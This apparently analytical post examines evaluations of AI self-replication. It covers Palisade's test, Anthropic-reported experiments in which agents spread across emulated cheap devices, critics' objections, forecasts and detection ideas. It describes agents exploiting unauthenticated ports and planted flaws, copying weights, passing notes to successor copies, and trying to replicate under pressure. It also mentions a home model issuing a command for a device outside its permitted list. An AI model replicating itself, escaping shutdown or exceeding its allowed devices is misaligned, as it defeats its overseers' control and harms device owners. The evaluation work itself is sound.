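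On RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, could sometimes do most of the component tasks. GPT-5 has more than three times that horizon but never completed the whole sequence in Palisade's test. The tests differ in too many ways to measure how much harder it is to do all the steps in sequence, but the results are consistent with UK AISI's warning that success on the component tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can replicate.

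### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

Palisade's agents needed servers with expensive chips. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported several separate experiments on replication without such servers in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They concluded that small models may be only months from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

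Researchers tested whether such hardware could run a model at all by splitting a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, no single box had enough memory to hold the model. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token piece of work would take 14 hours. The researchers split the model themselves, so the experiment did not show that the model could do this on its own.

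Another experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, could get Llama 3.1-8B running on hardware it had not seen before. Ordinary malware tends to fail at this because its author has to anticipate each kind of device. Qwen succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. These details come from *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

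The researchers also let failed agents leave notes for their successors. Qwen3.5-9B set up a model successfully 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% of the time in later ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that letting it consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did not help because the small model failed to come up with useful questions. An escaped agent's weights stay the same while defenses improve, but its copies could still get better at replicating by passing on what they learn, which could help them survive in the long term.

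In the experiment that drew the most attention, Zhou and Freeman tested the steps together. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and started the process on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them, and get a language model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

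Five trials leave a wide margin. A true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96% would be consistent with four successes.

Two features of the setup limit the result further. The devices had an open port that required no login, so the researchers call the outcome an upper bound on real-world success, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the emulated devices, so it directed the spread from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1-8B on each device. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and shutting down its server would presumably have stopped the spread.

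### Forecasting from the lag of small models

The warning about household devices depends on a small model being able to do the work that GLM-5.2 did from its server. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small open-weight models kept improving at their historical pace, one would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate.

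The reasoning relies on small models repeating what large ones did some time earlier:

date a small model passes = date a large model passed + lag

If a large model passes a test in June and small models usually trail large ones by nine months, a small model should pass the following March. An error in the estimated lag shifts the forecast only by the same amount. But the method can't predict when the first large model will pass, so it can be used only after that happens.

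It also assumes that a small model with the same general ability will do equally well at replication. Small differences at each step could matter a lot. Suppose an agent gets one independent try at each of the seven machines it has to spread to. With a 97% chance of success at each, it would reach them all in 81% of trials, about as often as GLM-5.2 did. With a 90% chance it would do so in 48%, and with a 70% chance in only 8%. A small model could therefore match GLM-5.2 on most benchmarks and still score far lower on the full test. Similarly, a model that rarely passes the full test may need only a modest improvement at each step to pass it often.

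Palisade's results suggest that the lag can be short. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 within about two months of that model's release, though with the help of a second agent. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 13% of runs, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded. Neither Qwen3.6 model came close to Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of runs.

The forecast runs to the end of December 2026, so it cannot fail before then. Confirming it would require repeating the eight-machine test with a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer in charge. A small model matching GLM-5.2 on a general benchmark would be weaker evidence, because small models had trouble combining the steps.

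Even if the forecast comes true on time, a model that can direct replication must still be small enough to run on the devices it spreads to. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. The models that fit comfortably on one cheap device are much weaker than those in the forecast. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It followed simple rules quickly, but when he asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. The four-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the computer had free.

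### The critics' objections

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the study showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Kurtzer pointed out, as Nolan reports, that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the machines required no password. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections.

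The agents' instructions to spread don't matter for a forecast of ability, though they would matter for a forecast of agents escaping on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure.

The missing password is a stronger objection. Palisade's test partly addresses it, because the agents in that test had to break in, but only through simple flaws that the researchers had planted.

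The most serious objection is that GLM-5.2 ran elsewhere, because it calls into question whether the experiment was self-replication at all. If a large model on a fixed server directs a program that installs small models on other machines, defenders can switch off that server, and the warning was mainly about replication with no such central point. In Palisade's demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights from machine to machine, so self-contained replication is possible, but on far more powerful hardware. The two results can't simply be added together, because an agent that can break into a familiar server and install a model on an unfamiliar device might still fail when it has to do both while running on a television box at a fraction of a token per second.

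Zhou and Freeman accept much of this. Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) reproduces part of an Ars Technica report, which also said the experiment had revealed significant challenges. The disagreement is largely about whether a result with these limits justified a headline about self-replication within months. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more favorable, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

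### Whether the thresholds were too high

Agents had an even chance of passing Palisade's test at a time horizon of perhaps seven or eight hours, while METR had judged that even 20 hours was too short for rogue replication. I think the figures differ because it is easier for an agent to copy itself than to survive afterward, not because METR set its bar too high. Palisade's agents didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check, keep a copy running for a week or recover from a shutdown, and METR based its judgment mainly on difficulties of that kind.

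The results are evidence against estimates that an agent would need to handle tasks much longer than 20 hours before it could copy itself. They also show that installing a model, which seemed to be one of the longest continuous parts of the work, is no longer much of an obstacle on suitable hardware.

Easy copying may also make survival easier. A replication in Palisade's test took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. An agent that spreads faster than defenders respond may not need to hide very well. If each copy carries its own weights, defenders also have to find every copy.

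But the speed is useful only while there are more machines to take. Servers that can run a capable model quickly are scarce and expensive, so their owners have reason to notice when something else is using them. Cheap household devices are plentiful and often neglected, but they are slow. A botnet called Kimwolf controlled more than two million devices at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers estimate a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but that its combined computing power would equal only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

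An agent would also spread more slowly across such devices, with the number of infected machines doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow from one to two million in about two months. Internet providers could look for television boxes that suddenly transfer gigabytes of data, and manufacturers could stop shipping devices with weak default passwords.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety policies even as scores on replication tests have risen. Anthropic's policy once treated replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model. A high score on a replication test therefore doesn't automatically oblige either company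 to act.

Evaluators could measure how much harder it is for an agent to survive than to copy itself by adding obstacles to the same test one at a time. They might require a login, then add a security team that looks for the agent, then make each copy pay for its own computing power. After each change, they would find the horizon an agent needs to pass half the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a login and a security team together raised it from 8 hours to 64. Agents' horizons would have to double three times to make up the difference, which would take 11 months if they double every 3.6 months and 21 months if they double every seven. If the required horizon barely changed, the case for a high threshold would be much weaker. If even the strongest agents always failed after an obstacle was added, and kept failing as their horizons grew, the obstacle would probably be something that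 task length doesn't measure.
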